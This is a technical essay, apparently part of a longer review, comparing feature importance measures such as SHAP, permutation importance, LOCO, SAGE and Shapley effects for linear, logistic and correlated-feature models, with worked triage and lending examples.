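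*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) develops a way to build a global picture from many local explanations, but warns that a single average mixes up how large an effect is and how many people it applies to, so a rare but large effect can look unimportant. The triage score f = A + B is an extreme case. The SHAP value of A is 9.9 for a patient with the rare emergency and −0.1 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is about 0.2, against 1.5 for B.

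Lundberg and colleagues found a milder case in a model of mortality based on a national health survey of 9,932 people. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority whose blood pressure was high. They recommend a plot with one dot per person for each feature, which shows how large the effects are and how common they are.

### Whether average influence is importance

Främling's more basic objection to the global score is that SHAP values measure influence, which changes from case to case even when the weights are fixed. Suppose, for example, that a 15-credit course counts for half of a student's average and a 5-credit course for one sixth. Half the class gets 78% in the large course and the other half 82%, while grades in the small course are split evenly between 40% and 100%. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 × 2 = 1 percentage point for the large course and 30/6 = 5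 points for the small one. The small course looks five times as important, although a student who stopped working in the large one could lose far more.

However, the 5 points accurately describe this class. If a dean wants to know why some students have better grade averages than others, the answer is the small course. Nobody failed the large course, so the effect that failing it would have had explains none of the differences. A global summary of a model's predictions for real people should arguably report how far each feature moves those predictions. The average does this, and it measures what Achen calls dispersion importance.

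Främling is right that the average isn't a weight, and a student deciding where to study harder shouldn't use it as one. But this objection is about the label and doesn't show that the average fails to measure what it is meant to. The problem in practice is that a bar chart headed "feature importance" looks the same whether it shows weights or averages.

Borgonovo and colleagues worry instead that the choice of how to combine local scores may be ad hoc, since an analyst could take the mean, the largest absolute value or the 95th percentile. They suggest checking the result against a score designed for whole datasets, such as a share of variance. Even that score can hide differences between groups. In their insurance data, age had the largest variance-based Shapley value overall, but among customers aged 30 to 40 the most important feature was whether the person had had a transplant.

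### What developers make of several rankings

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied how model developers use these global scores. They first interviewed ten who had experience with explanation software. All ten had used rankings by mean absolute value in their work, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to describe it to colleagues. But one called ranking features "somewhat arbitrary", and some pointed out that the mean gives little weight to features that are rarely present but have a large influence when they are.

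Okeson and colleagues then compared the mean absolute value with three other summaries of the same SHAP values. The range is the highest SHAP value minus the lowest. The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th. The last summary is the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three by absolute SHAP value. The triage score has only two features, so in the table below we count how often each comes first:

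| Summary of SHAP values | A (rare emergency) | B (general severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Range | 10 | 6 |
| Typical range | 0 | 5.4 |
| Share of patients for whom it comes first | 4% | 96% |

Only the range ranks A first. In a linear model, the range of a feature's SHAP values is |w_j| R_j, so it ranks features exactly as utility weights and CI do. The 4% is misleading because about three quarters of those patients don't have the emergency. A's score for them is only −0.1, but their general severity is so close to average that its score is even smaller in absolute value.

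Okeson and colleagues found similar reversals in two trained models. One used US census data (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, with 0.73 compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while hours worked was for 34%. The other model was trained on NHANES, the health survey that Lundberg and colleagues used, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, which suggests that a few unusual patients caused the red cell count's large range.

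Seven of the ten developers returned for a second study. Each spent about an hour with one of the two models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Both times, the interviewer asked them what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

Most developers described the model in terms of a few top features when they saw one ranking, but they became less sure when they saw four. One said "So now I'm a little confused" and didn't know which ranking to trust. Five of the seven talked about looking for features on which the rankings disagreed, either to learn more about the model or to find errors. The extra rankings also led one developer to look more closely at diastolic blood pressure and notice a group of patients with readings below 20. Such readings are hardly realistic and were probably missing or mistyped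 values.

Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce overconfidence, so they counted the added doubt as a success. That is reasonable, since the first answers were too simple, but seven experienced users and two datasets are a small basis for conclusions about developers in general. All the participants saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from taking a second look. The study also recorded how confident people were but didn't test whether their beliefs about the model had become more accurate. Several participants worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings, and one admitted that it would be easy to skip the comparison under the usual pressure at work.

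## Linear models with independent features: when the definitions agree

The triage score f = A + B has two independent features and no interactions, yet four summaries of the same SHAP values disagree about which feature matters more. Utility weights and accuracy scores add to the disagreement. The reason is easier to find in a linear model because changing feature j by some amount always changes the prediction by w_j times that amount. The scores differ only in how far they move the feature and how they average the results.

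### From definitions to formulas

CI and the utility weight both equal |w_j| R_j / Σ |w_i| R_i, where R_j is the range of feature j. The mean absolute SHAP value is |w_j| times the feature's mean absolute deviation.

*CIMLA* (2023) takes the root mean square of the local SHAP values, which equals |w_j| times the standard deviation of feature j.

Permutation importance takes a little more work. Let r = y − f(x) be the residual, the part of the outcome that the model gets wrong, and let X_j′ be the shuffled value. After shuffling, the error is r + w_j (X_j − X_j′). Squaring it, averaging over the data and subtracting the original squared error gives

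PI_j = 2 w_j² Var(X_j) + 2 w_j Cov(r, X_j)

The first term contains a 2 because the average squared difference between two independent draws of a feature is twice its variance. The second term is zero if the residuals are uncorrelated with the feature, which least squares guarantees on the training data. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) derives 2w_j² Var(X_j) for normally distributed data, and *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves the equivalent result for any least-squares fit.

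Fisher and colleagues give a formula for permutation importance that also covers badly fitted linear models. With independent features it reduces to 2w_j Cov(y, X_j), which equals 2w_j² Var(X_j) + 2w_j Cov(r, X_j), where r is the residual. The second term matters for the exaggerating model from earlier, which predicts 2x when the outcome is x. If x has a variance of 1, the first term is 8. The residual is −x, so the second term is −4 and the permutation importance is 4.

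Under absolute error, the formula is simple only if the model fits perfectly. The error after shuffling is then |w_j (X_j − X_j′)|, so

PI_j = |w_j| E|X_j − X_j′|

We'll call E|X_j − X_j′| the mean gap. It is the average distance between two randomly chosen values of the feature.

LOCO refits the model without X_j. Because the features are independent, the others contain no information about X_j, so the best refitted model replaces w_j x_j with its average, which it absorbs into the intercept. The squared error then rises by w_j² Var(X_j). *Feature Importance* (2023) gives the general formula for this increase in a linear model as w_j² times the mean squared error of the best prediction of X_j from the other features. When the features are independent, the best prediction is the mean of X_j, and its mean squared error is Var(X_j).

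LOCO is thus half the permutation importance. Shuffling replaces a feature's true value with a random one, while refitting without the feature replaces it with the average, which is a better guess. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, take the square root of both scores, which gives √2 |w_j| for permutation and |w_j| for LOCO when the features are independent with a variance of 1. They also find that the square root of LOCO is proportional to the t-statistic that regression software reports for each coefficient.

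With independent features, SAGE gives feature j the same credit in every order:

SAGE_j = 2 w_j Cov(y, X_j) − w_j² Var(X_j)

*Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) interprets the first term as how well the feature's contribution agrees with the outcomes in the test data, and the second as the extra variance that the feature gives the predictions. A feature has a positive SAGE value only if the agreement outweighs the variance. In the exaggerating model both terms are 4, so the score is zero. If the residuals are uncorrelated with the feature, Cov(y, X_j) equals w_j Var(X_j) and the score is w_j² Var(X_j), the same as LOCO. Covert and colleagues describe SAGE as the best additive approximation to the predictive power of every set of features. Here the approximation is exact, because the power of any set is the sum of its members' scores.

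Because the features are independent, the variance of a linear model is the sum of the variances of its terms, so Var(f(X)) = Σ w_j² Var(X_j). The model has no interactions, so three variance-based scores, the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect, all give feature j the same share of the variance, w_j² Var(X_j) / Var(f(X)).

The table collects the results. It ignores the sign of w_j and leaves out the division by the total in CI and utility weights.

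| Score | Formula | Condition on the model's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weight, CI | w_j × range | None |
| Root-mean-square SHAP value | w_j × standard deviation | None |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | w_j × mean absolute deviation | None |
| Permutation importance, absolute error | w_j × mean gap | Perfect fit |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 2 × w_j² × variance | Residuals uncorrelated with the feature |
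| SAGE, squared error | w_j² × variance | Residuals uncorrelated with the feature |
| LOCO, squared error | w_j² × variance | Full and refitted models both the best possible |
| Variance-based scores | w_j² × variance | None |

Every score is a coefficient times a measure of spread, and some scores square the product.

Several older regression measures belong with the squared scores. Grömping notes that when regressors are uncorrelated, three measures each sum to R² over the features: the squared correlation with the outcome, the squared standardized coefficient, and the fall in R² when a feature leaves the model. For a least-squares fit all three equal w_j² Var(X_j) / Var(y), so the choice among them, which Darlington's and Achen's successors debated, makes no difference in this case. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, reach a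 similar conclusion about three definitions based on predictive accuracy: a feature's value on its own, its value after all the others, and its Shapley value. Under squared error these coincide only in very special cases, such as an additive model with independent features.

### When the shares match

To compare scores that have different units, we can divide each by its total over all the features. Suppose that the features all have the same distribution apart from shifts and changes of scale. Two features that take every value in their ranges equally often are an example, even if one runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 50 to 90. If feature j is b_j times as wide as some standard version, its range, standard deviation, mean absolute deviation and mean gap are all b_j times as large too. The spread of the standard version is a common factor that cancels, and every unsquared score gives feature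 j the share

|w_j| b_j / Σ |w_i| b_i

The squared scores use the square of each product, which keeps the ranking but gives the leading features a larger share. If one feature's product is twice another's, the importance is split 67% to 33% under the unsquared scores and 80% to 20% under the squared scores.

Features with different distributions are another matter. The next table gives three measures of spread for a feature whose range is 1.

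| Distribution | Standard deviation | Mean absolute deviation | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.289 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 0 or 1, each half the time | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 for 99% of cases, 1 for the rest | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A yes-or-no feature that splits the data evenly has twice the mean absolute deviation of an evenly spread feature with the same range, but only 1.5 times the mean gap. If a model contains both kinds, the mean absolute SHAP value and absolute-error permutation importance can't give the same shares, and neither can match CI.

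The disagreement with CI is asymmetric. A feature's mean absolute deviation is at most half its range, so its mean absolute SHAP value is at most |w_j| R_j / 2. A feature that can change the output only slightly therefore can't have a large mean absolute SHAP value, but one that can change it a lot may still have a tiny one.

Normally distributed features cause a different problem for CI because they have no natural limits. The average range is about 5.0 standard deviations in a sample of 100 values and about 6.5 in a sample of 1,000. If the analyst takes ranges from the data, collecting more rows will make a normal feature look more important relative to a binary one. The other scores converge as the sample grows.

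### Främling's linear test

Främling compared three global scores on the function

f = 0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4

The training data contained all 194,481 combinations of the four features, with each feature running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A linear model fitted the data perfectly. Främling computed CI, the mean absolute SHAP value and permutation importance with absolute error, and divided each of the last two by its total across the features. Averaged over 50 runs, all three measures gave the features importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

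CI didn't vary between runs, while the SHAP share of x_1 was 0.40 ± 0.05. The SHAP calculation took 27,786 seconds, compared with 713 for CI and 1,460 for permutation importance. The formula for a linear model's SHAP values needs no sampling, so it avoids both the variation and the long running time.

Främling cites this test as evidence that the definitions from decision theory and machine learning are similar in practice for linear models. That conclusion is too general, because the formulas show that the agreement came from the test's design. All four features had the same distribution, so the three kinds of spread canceled. They also had the same range, so the shares equaled the coefficients. Permutation importance used absolute error on an outcome without noise, so it was proportional to the coefficients rather than their squares. The table shows the effect of changing these choices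 one at a time.

| Version of the test | Score | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All three scores | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Squared error | Permutation importance | 53.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| x_4 runs from 0 to 10 | All three scores | 21.1% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 52.6% |
| x_4 is 0 or 1, each half the time | CI | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| | Mean absolute SHAP value | 36.7% | 27.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
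| | Permutation, absolute error | 38.3% | 28.8% | 19.2% | 13.7% |

When x_4 has a wider range, the scores still agree but no longer recover the coefficients. When x_4 is binary, the CI of x_3 is still twice that of x_4, but their mean SHAP values are almost equal.

Other simulations also gave all the features the same distribution. Hooker and Mentch used ten features, each with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and coefficients between 0 and 1.5. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the same order for linear models, random forests and neural networks, and the five features with equal coefficients tied. This is evidence that the ranking can stay the same when the model changes, but the features differed only in their coefficients. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) tested a score based on the spread of a feature's average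 effect, using two independent features with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ratio of the two features' scores was 1.65, close to the true ratio of 1.67. Neither simulation could have revealed a disagreement caused by differences in the features' distributions.

### The triage score

In f = A + B, both coefficients are 1, so differences between the scores come entirely from the spread of A and B. A is 10 for 1% of patients and 0 for the rest, and B takes all values from 0 to 6 equally often. For the scores that need outcomes, we assume f equals each patient's true severity.

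| Score | A (rare emergency) | B (general severity) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (CI, utility weight) | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |
| Root-mean-square SHAP value | 0.995 | 1.732 | 36.5% |
| LOCO, SAGE, variance | 0.99 | 3 | 24.8% |
| Permutation, squared error | 1.98 | 6 | 24.8% |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.198 | 1.5 | 11.7% |
| Permutation, absolute error | 0.198 | 2 | 9.0% |

Feature A has almost two thirds of the total importance by range but less than a tenth by absolute-error permutation. The ranking reverses even though the model is linear, the features are independent and the fit is perfect, so more data or a better model would not make the scores agree.

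Squaring reduced the weakest feature's share in Främling's test, but in the triage score the squared scores give A more than twice the share that the mean absolute SHAP value does. A's contribution is usually close to its average but occasionally very far from it, and squaring gives large deviations more weight.

The two losses can therefore rank the features differently. A would overtake B on squared-error scores if the emergency affected more than about 3.1% of patients, on mean absolute SHAP values above 8.2%, and on absolute-error permutation importance above 11.3%. At 5%, permutation importance would rank A first with squared error and B first with absolute error.

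LOCO changes in the same way if the analyst trains and scores the models with absolute error. A model without A then minimizes its error by predicting as if nobody has the emergency, which gives an average error of 0.1. A model without B has an average error of 1.5, so A's share of LOCO is 6.3% instead of 24.8%. Whether a score is squared depends on the loss, rather than on the choice between shuffling and refitting.

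### Noise in the outcome

Real outcomes contain noise that no feature explains. This noise doesn't affect squared-error permutation importance as long as it is uncorrelated with the feature, because the same noise is in the error before and after shuffling and cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

Noise doesn't cancel out of permutation importance under absolute error. If a prediction was exactly right, moving it by d adds |d| to the error, but if it was too low by more than d, raising it by d reduces the error. With noise, these reductions offset some of the harm from shuffling, and they offset the largest share when the shifts are small.

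We can work this out exactly for noise that is equally likely to take any value between −s and s. A shift of size d then raises the average absolute error by

- d² / 2s, if d is no larger than s
- d − s/2, if d is larger than s

If s is at least as large as the biggest shift that shuffling can cause, the first line applies to every row and the permutation importance becomes w_j² Var(X_j) / s, which gives the same shares as squared error. The biggest possible shift in Främling's test is 0.4, so adding noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the outcome would change the absolute-error shares from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 53, 30, 13 and 3%, even though the model and features stay the same.

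The triage score changes in the opposite direction, because squaring favors A:

| Noise in true severity | A's share, absolute-error permutation |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0% |
| Between −3 and 3 | 15.2% |
| Between −6 and 6 | 21.7% |
| Between −10 and 10 | 24.8% |

Two hospitals could use the same triage model on identical populations and get different shares because one of them measures severity less precisely. Absolute error is therefore a poor choice for comparing shares across datasets, even though it recovered the coefficients in Främling's test.

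### What standardizing does

Analysts often standardize features before fitting a model, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ordinary least squares then makes the same predictions as before, but each coefficient w_j is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation. In the triage score, the coefficients change from 1 and 1 to 0.995 and 1.732.

Standardizing the features doesn't change any of the scores in the tables, because dividing a feature by its standard deviation multiplies its coefficient by the same amount. It only changes which score one can read directly from the coefficients. Hooker and Mentch note that with standardized features, permutation importance equals the squared coefficient, apart from a constant factor. The root-mean-square SHAP value in *CIMLA* becomes the coefficient itself. If each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 instead,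 the coefficients are proportional to CI.

Standardizing gives every feature a standard deviation of 1 but can't give them all the same distribution, so it doesn't make the definitions agree. After standardizing, A still has a larger range than B (about 10 versus about 3.5) but a smaller mean absolute deviation (about 0.2 versus 0.87).

Grömping objects that scaling a regressor by its spread adds an artificial element to the coefficient, which then measures neither theoretical importance nor influence on the outcome's variability. The objection about theoretical importance always applies, since theoretical importance concerns the effect of a one-unit change in a feature. But when features are independent, the squared standardized coefficient does measure influence on variability, because it equals the feature's share of the outcome's variance.

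The opposite view is that the coefficient alone should count. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* describes an axiom by Verdinelli and Wasserman under which the importance of a feature in a linear model must equal its squared coefficient. LOCO satisfies this for independent features only if each has a variance of 1. Under the axiom, recording height in meters instead of centimeters would multiply its importance by 10,000, so the axiom is reasonable only once someone has chosen comparable units, for example by standardizing the features.

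Penalized methods such as lasso and ridge are an exception. Their penalties depend on the size of the coefficients, so rescaling a feature changes the fitted model and can change every score.

### The same model at different inputs

In a linear model, CI is the same for every input, but the local versions of the other scores vary. For example, they differ between a patient with the emergency and a general severity of 0 and a patient without the emergency and a general severity of 3.

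| Local score | Emergency, B = 0: A | Emergency, B = 0: B | No emergency, B = 3: A | No emergency, B = 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| SHAP value | 9.9 | −3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Permutation, squared error | 99 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| SAGE, squared error | 68.3 | −20.7 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each permutation score comes from replacing one patient's value for a feature with a random value from the data. If the model fits perfectly, the expected rise in squared error is w_j² times the sum of the feature's variance and the squared distance of the patient's value from the mean. This is zero only if the coefficient or the variance is zero. B therefore has a permutation score of 3 for the second patient, although its SHAP value is zero. The permutation score partly addresses Främling's complaint about null explanations, but computing it requires the true outcome.

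When the fit is perfect, a feature's local SAGE value is its SHAP value multiplied by the difference between the prediction and the average. The first patient's score of 10 is 6.9 above average, so A's value is 9.9 × 6.9 = 68.3. B's value is negative because the patient's actual score is high, and learning that their general severity is low makes the prediction worse. Unlike a SHAP value, a local SAGE value depends on the other features even in a linear model.

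### Logistic regression

Many models that people call linear predict a probability. Logistic regression, which banks use to predict default, computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability p. The sum is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The formulas for CI, SHAP values and variance apply if we treat the log-odds as the output, but not if we treat the probability as the output.

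The conversion from log-odds to probability follows an S-shaped curve. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising them from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. The effect of one feature on the probability therefore depends on the values of the others.

Even CI therefore varies between applicants. For example, a feature might have a coefficient of 2 and run from 0 to 1. If an applicant's other features give log-odds of −1, changing this feature can move the probability from 27% to 73%, a CI of 0.46. If they give log-odds of 3, the probability can only move from 95% to 99%, a CI of 0.04. Främling's software normally uses the probability as a classifier's output, so its CI scores for a logistic regression are local even though the underlying sum is linear.

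SHAP values have a further complication because they depend on averages, and converting average log-odds to a probability gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%, but the two probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, or log-odds of about 1.05. Converting the baseline of an explanation therefore isn't enough to move the explanation from one scale to the other.

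To measure how much this matters, Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases with two independent, normally distributed features and computed SHAP values for the log-odds, the probability and the final decision to accept or reject. The table gives the global importance of the first feature divided by that of the second when the average log-odds are 0. The first column is each coefficient times the feature's standard deviation.

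| Coefficient × standard deviation | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |

On the log-odds scale, the linear formula correctly predicts the ratio of the two features' importance. On the probability scale, the ratio is nearly the same if the log-odds vary little, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short range. When the log-odds vary more, the ratio increases in favor of the stronger feature. An increase from 5.00 to 6.41 raises that feature's share of the total importance only from 83% to 87%, and it ranks first on every scale.

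SHAP values for single cases are less stable across the model's outputs. With products of 2 and 1, a feature's SHAP value had opposite signs for log-odds and probability in 6.5% of cases, and the most important feature differed in 3.5%. The signs for log-odds and the final decision differed in 21.6% of cases, so an applicant could learn that a feature raised their log-odds but counted against them in the decision.

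Both features in this simulation had the same type of distribution, which is the most favorable case for agreement. The global ranking can also change in a trained model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the order of features in a SHAP summary plot differs depending on whether the model's output is expressed in log-odds or probability.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people actually use, so a bank that accepts or rejects applicants should explain the decision, and one that estimates its losses should explain the probability. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes drawbacks to both the probability and log-odds scales. A few SHAP values for a probability can add up to less than 0 or more than 1, and few people can interpret a contribution to log-odds. The paper treats the choice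 as more practical than mathematical. For a refused applicant, Kumar and Chandran's advice seems right in principle, but the decision is the hardest output to explain reliably, because its SHAP values jump when a tiny change in the applicant's data crosses the threshold. The probability is often the better compromise, if the explanation names the scale.

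## Correlated features: the model's coefficients against the information in the data

In a linear model with independent features, scores disagree mostly because they measure a feature's spread differently. Correlation adds another source of disagreement because some scores depend only on the coefficients, while others also depend on the correlations. The coefficients show how the model uses each feature, and the correlations determine how much of that feature's information is also available from the others.

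### Which formulas change

When features are correlated, CI, marginal SHAP values and squared-error permutation importance still depend on the model's coefficients. CI changes one input at a time, so feature j can still change the output by |w_j| R_j. The marginal SHAP value remains w_j (x_j − E[X_j]). Permutation importance remains 2w_j² Var(X_j) if the residuals are uncorrelated with the feature, because the derivation doesn't require independent features.

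LOCO does change, because a model refitted without feature j can partly reconstruct it from the others. Let R_j² be the share of feature j's variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. The refitted linear model loses only the unexplained part, so

LOCO_j = w_j² Var(X_j) (1 − R_j²)

In the courier data, distance and parcels have a correlation of 0.6, so R_j² is 0.36 for each. Both have a variance of 2, and their least-squares coefficients are 1.41 and 1.66. The formula gives 2.5 and 3.5, the same scores we found by refitting.

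Shapley effects divide the shared information among the features that carry it. To compare the three approaches, take three features, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1. X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.8, and X_3 is independent of both.

| Score | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LOCO | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Shapley effect (in units of variance) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

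The correlated features, X_1 and X_2, are as important as X_3 under permutation, less important under LOCO and more important under Shapley effects. X_1 alone predicts much more of the output than X_3 does because it also predicts most of X_2, but it adds little once we know X_2.

Removing X_1 and X_2 together would raise the squared error by 3.6, five times the sum of their LOCO scores. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; originally titled *Please Stop Permuting Features*) notes that no single-feature score reveals this joint importance. It recommends removing or permuting features in pairs and then refitting the model.

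### A feature the model ignores

The disagreement is sharpest when the model doesn't use one of the features. Suppose a bank's score is f = X_1, where X_1 is the applicant's income. The bank also records X_2, the value of the applicant's home, but the model gives it a coefficient of 0. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The true outcome is f plus noise unrelated to either feature.

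| Score | Income (coefficient 1) | Home value (coefficient 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.36 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional removal; Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Marginal SHAP value | x_1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP value | x_1 − 0.4x_2 | 0.4x_2 |

To compute the Shapley effects, we first find the share of the variance of f that each set of features can predict. Income predicts all of it, and home value alone predicts 0.8² = 0.64. If we learn income first, income gets 1 and home value gets 0. If we learn home value first, home value gets 0.64 and income gets the remaining 0.36. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley effects of 0.68 for income and 0.32 for home value.

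The conditional SHAP values average over the same two orders. If we know only the home value, the expected income is 0.8x_2, so the expected prediction changes from 0 to 0.8x_2. If we already know the income, the home value adds nothing. The home value's conditional SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, 0.4x_2.

The two kinds of SHAP value can have opposite signs for the same feature. For an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a home value of 2, the score is 0.5. Marginal removal attributes all of it to income. Conditional removal gives home value +0.8 and income −0.3, because this income is low for someone with such an expensive home. The applicant would be told that their income counted against them, although a lower income would have reduced the score.

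An unused feature can also outrank a used one. If the bank adds an independent feature X_3 with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.5, the Shapley effect of X_3 is 0.25, less than the 0.32 for home value, which the model does not use.

### Averaging over orderings

Statisticians reached the same division of credit decades before SHAP. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the features to a regression one at a time, recording how much each one raises the explained variance, and averaging these increases over all possible orders. According to Grömping, Kruskal made the method known in 1987, and Stufken pointed out in 1992 that one later version of it was the Shapley value.

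For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, Grömping's formula for the first feature's share is

w_1² + w_1 w_2 ρ + ½ (w_2² − w_1²) ρ²

The middle term is half the variance that the two features produce jointly. The last term moves credit from the feature with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller. With coefficients of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8, the shares are again 0.68 and 0.32.

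Wallard (2015), in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, warns market researchers that this transfer can change the ranking. Companies that use such scores to decide which aspect of a service to improve may be misled if they read a share of variance as the effect of an improvement.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a feature with a coefficient of zero should get any credit. Grömping calls the requirement that it get none "exclusion". Barry Feldman designed a weighted average over orderings to satisfy it. He gives more weight to orderings that begin with the features that explain most, and no weight to an ordering in which a feature with a zero coefficient comes before one with a nonzero coefficient. In the bank example, his method gives the two features shares of 1 and 0.

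Grömping compared the two averages on data from 182 Swiss provinces, with a fertility index as the outcome. Both ranked education first. Feldman's method gave education a large share and army exam results a much smaller one. The unweighted average gave less to education and more to the exam results.

Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction, since a feature with a zero coefficient adds nothing once the others are available. She rejects it as a general rule for causal questions. If a larger home causes a higher income, perhaps because the owner rents out rooms, home value affects the outcome through income and deserves some credit. It deserves no credit if income determines what home people can afford, because home value then has no effect on the outcome. The regression is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from its coefficients which one is true.

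An older proposal, by Hoffman in 1960, multiplies each feature's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. Grömping and many others reject it because the shares can be negative. But SAGE with marginal removal has the same property. For a linear model whose residuals are uncorrelated with the features, averaging over orders gives

SAGE_j = w_j Cov(y, X_j)

which is Hoffman's share times the variance of the outcome. Suppose the true relationship is y = X_1 − 0.5X_2, with the same correlation of 0.8, and the model matches it exactly. X_2 then has a SAGE value of −0.15, although removing it and refitting would raise the squared error by 0.09. With independent features, a negative SAGE value is a sign that the model uses a feature badly. With correlated features, it can occur in a perfect model.

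### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal but approximated it with marginal removal, which was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP values should have been defined with marginal removal. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

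They distinguish an applicant's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The entries cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one entry, we should change it without affecting the others, which means drawing the others from their usual distribution. Typing in a high home value doesn't change the income entry, even though an applicant with a high home value probably has a high income too.

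Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model f = x_1 and two binary features that are always equal. Conditional removal gives half the credit to x_2, which the model doesn't use. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem that a player who never adds anything gets no credit, because the theorem applies to the game v, not to the model f. In the conditional game, learning x_2 changes the expected prediction, so x_2 does add something.

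Chen and colleagues think the right kind of removal depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal removal for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They tested this on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they replaced as many as ten features with their average values, starting with the feature that SHAP ranked as most harmful. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the SHAP ranking used marginal removal than when it used conditional removal.

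This result follows from the formula for linear models. On the log-odds scale, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its mean, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment confirms what marginal values measure, but it can't show that applicants should want that measurement.

Chen and colleagues recommend spreading credit among correlated features when the goal is to discover facts about the world. They used gene expression data from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them by marginal SHAP values.

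Conditional removal helps here because a dropped gene may be one of the true ones, but it can also credit a gene that has no effect, as it does with home value in the bank example. An elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, also spreads the credit, because the model itself gives weight to several correlated genes. With an elastic net, marginal SHAP values recovered about as many true genes as conditional values did. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

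Conditional removal may also help auditors find signs that a lending model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature the bank left out. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality without body mass index (BMI), and BMI still had nonzero conditional SHAP values because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. However, adding BMI to the features being explained also reduced the importance of the others, so the explanation of an unchanged model depends on which unused columns the analyst includes. A table of correlations would identify the same proxies.

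*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of removal that accounts for causal relations among the features. In the bank example, if home value causes income, setting home value to x_2 changes expected income to 0.8x_2, and home value gets 0.4x_2, the same as under conditional removal. If income causes home value, or something else causes both, setting home value leaves income unchanged, and home value gets 0, as under marginal removal. This solves Grömping's problem in principle, but only if the analyst already knows the causal structure.

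### A theorem about duplicated features

It would be convenient if a perfect model always had the same feature importances as the data it predicts. Harel and colleagues prove that this requirement conflicts with two others. The three properties are:

- **Data-model consistency:** If a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each feature has the same importance for the model as for the data.
- **Dummy feature:** If changing a feature never changes the model's output, that feature has zero importance.
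- **Triviality:** If a set of features has any value, at least one feature in the set has nonzero importance.

The proof uses two identical features that fully determine the outcome. One model uses only the first copy and another uses only the second, and both predict perfectly. By the dummy property, the copy that a model doesn't use has zero importance for that model. By consistency, both copies must then have zero importance for the data. By triviality, the data would contain no information about the outcome, which contradicts the assumption that the two copies determine it.

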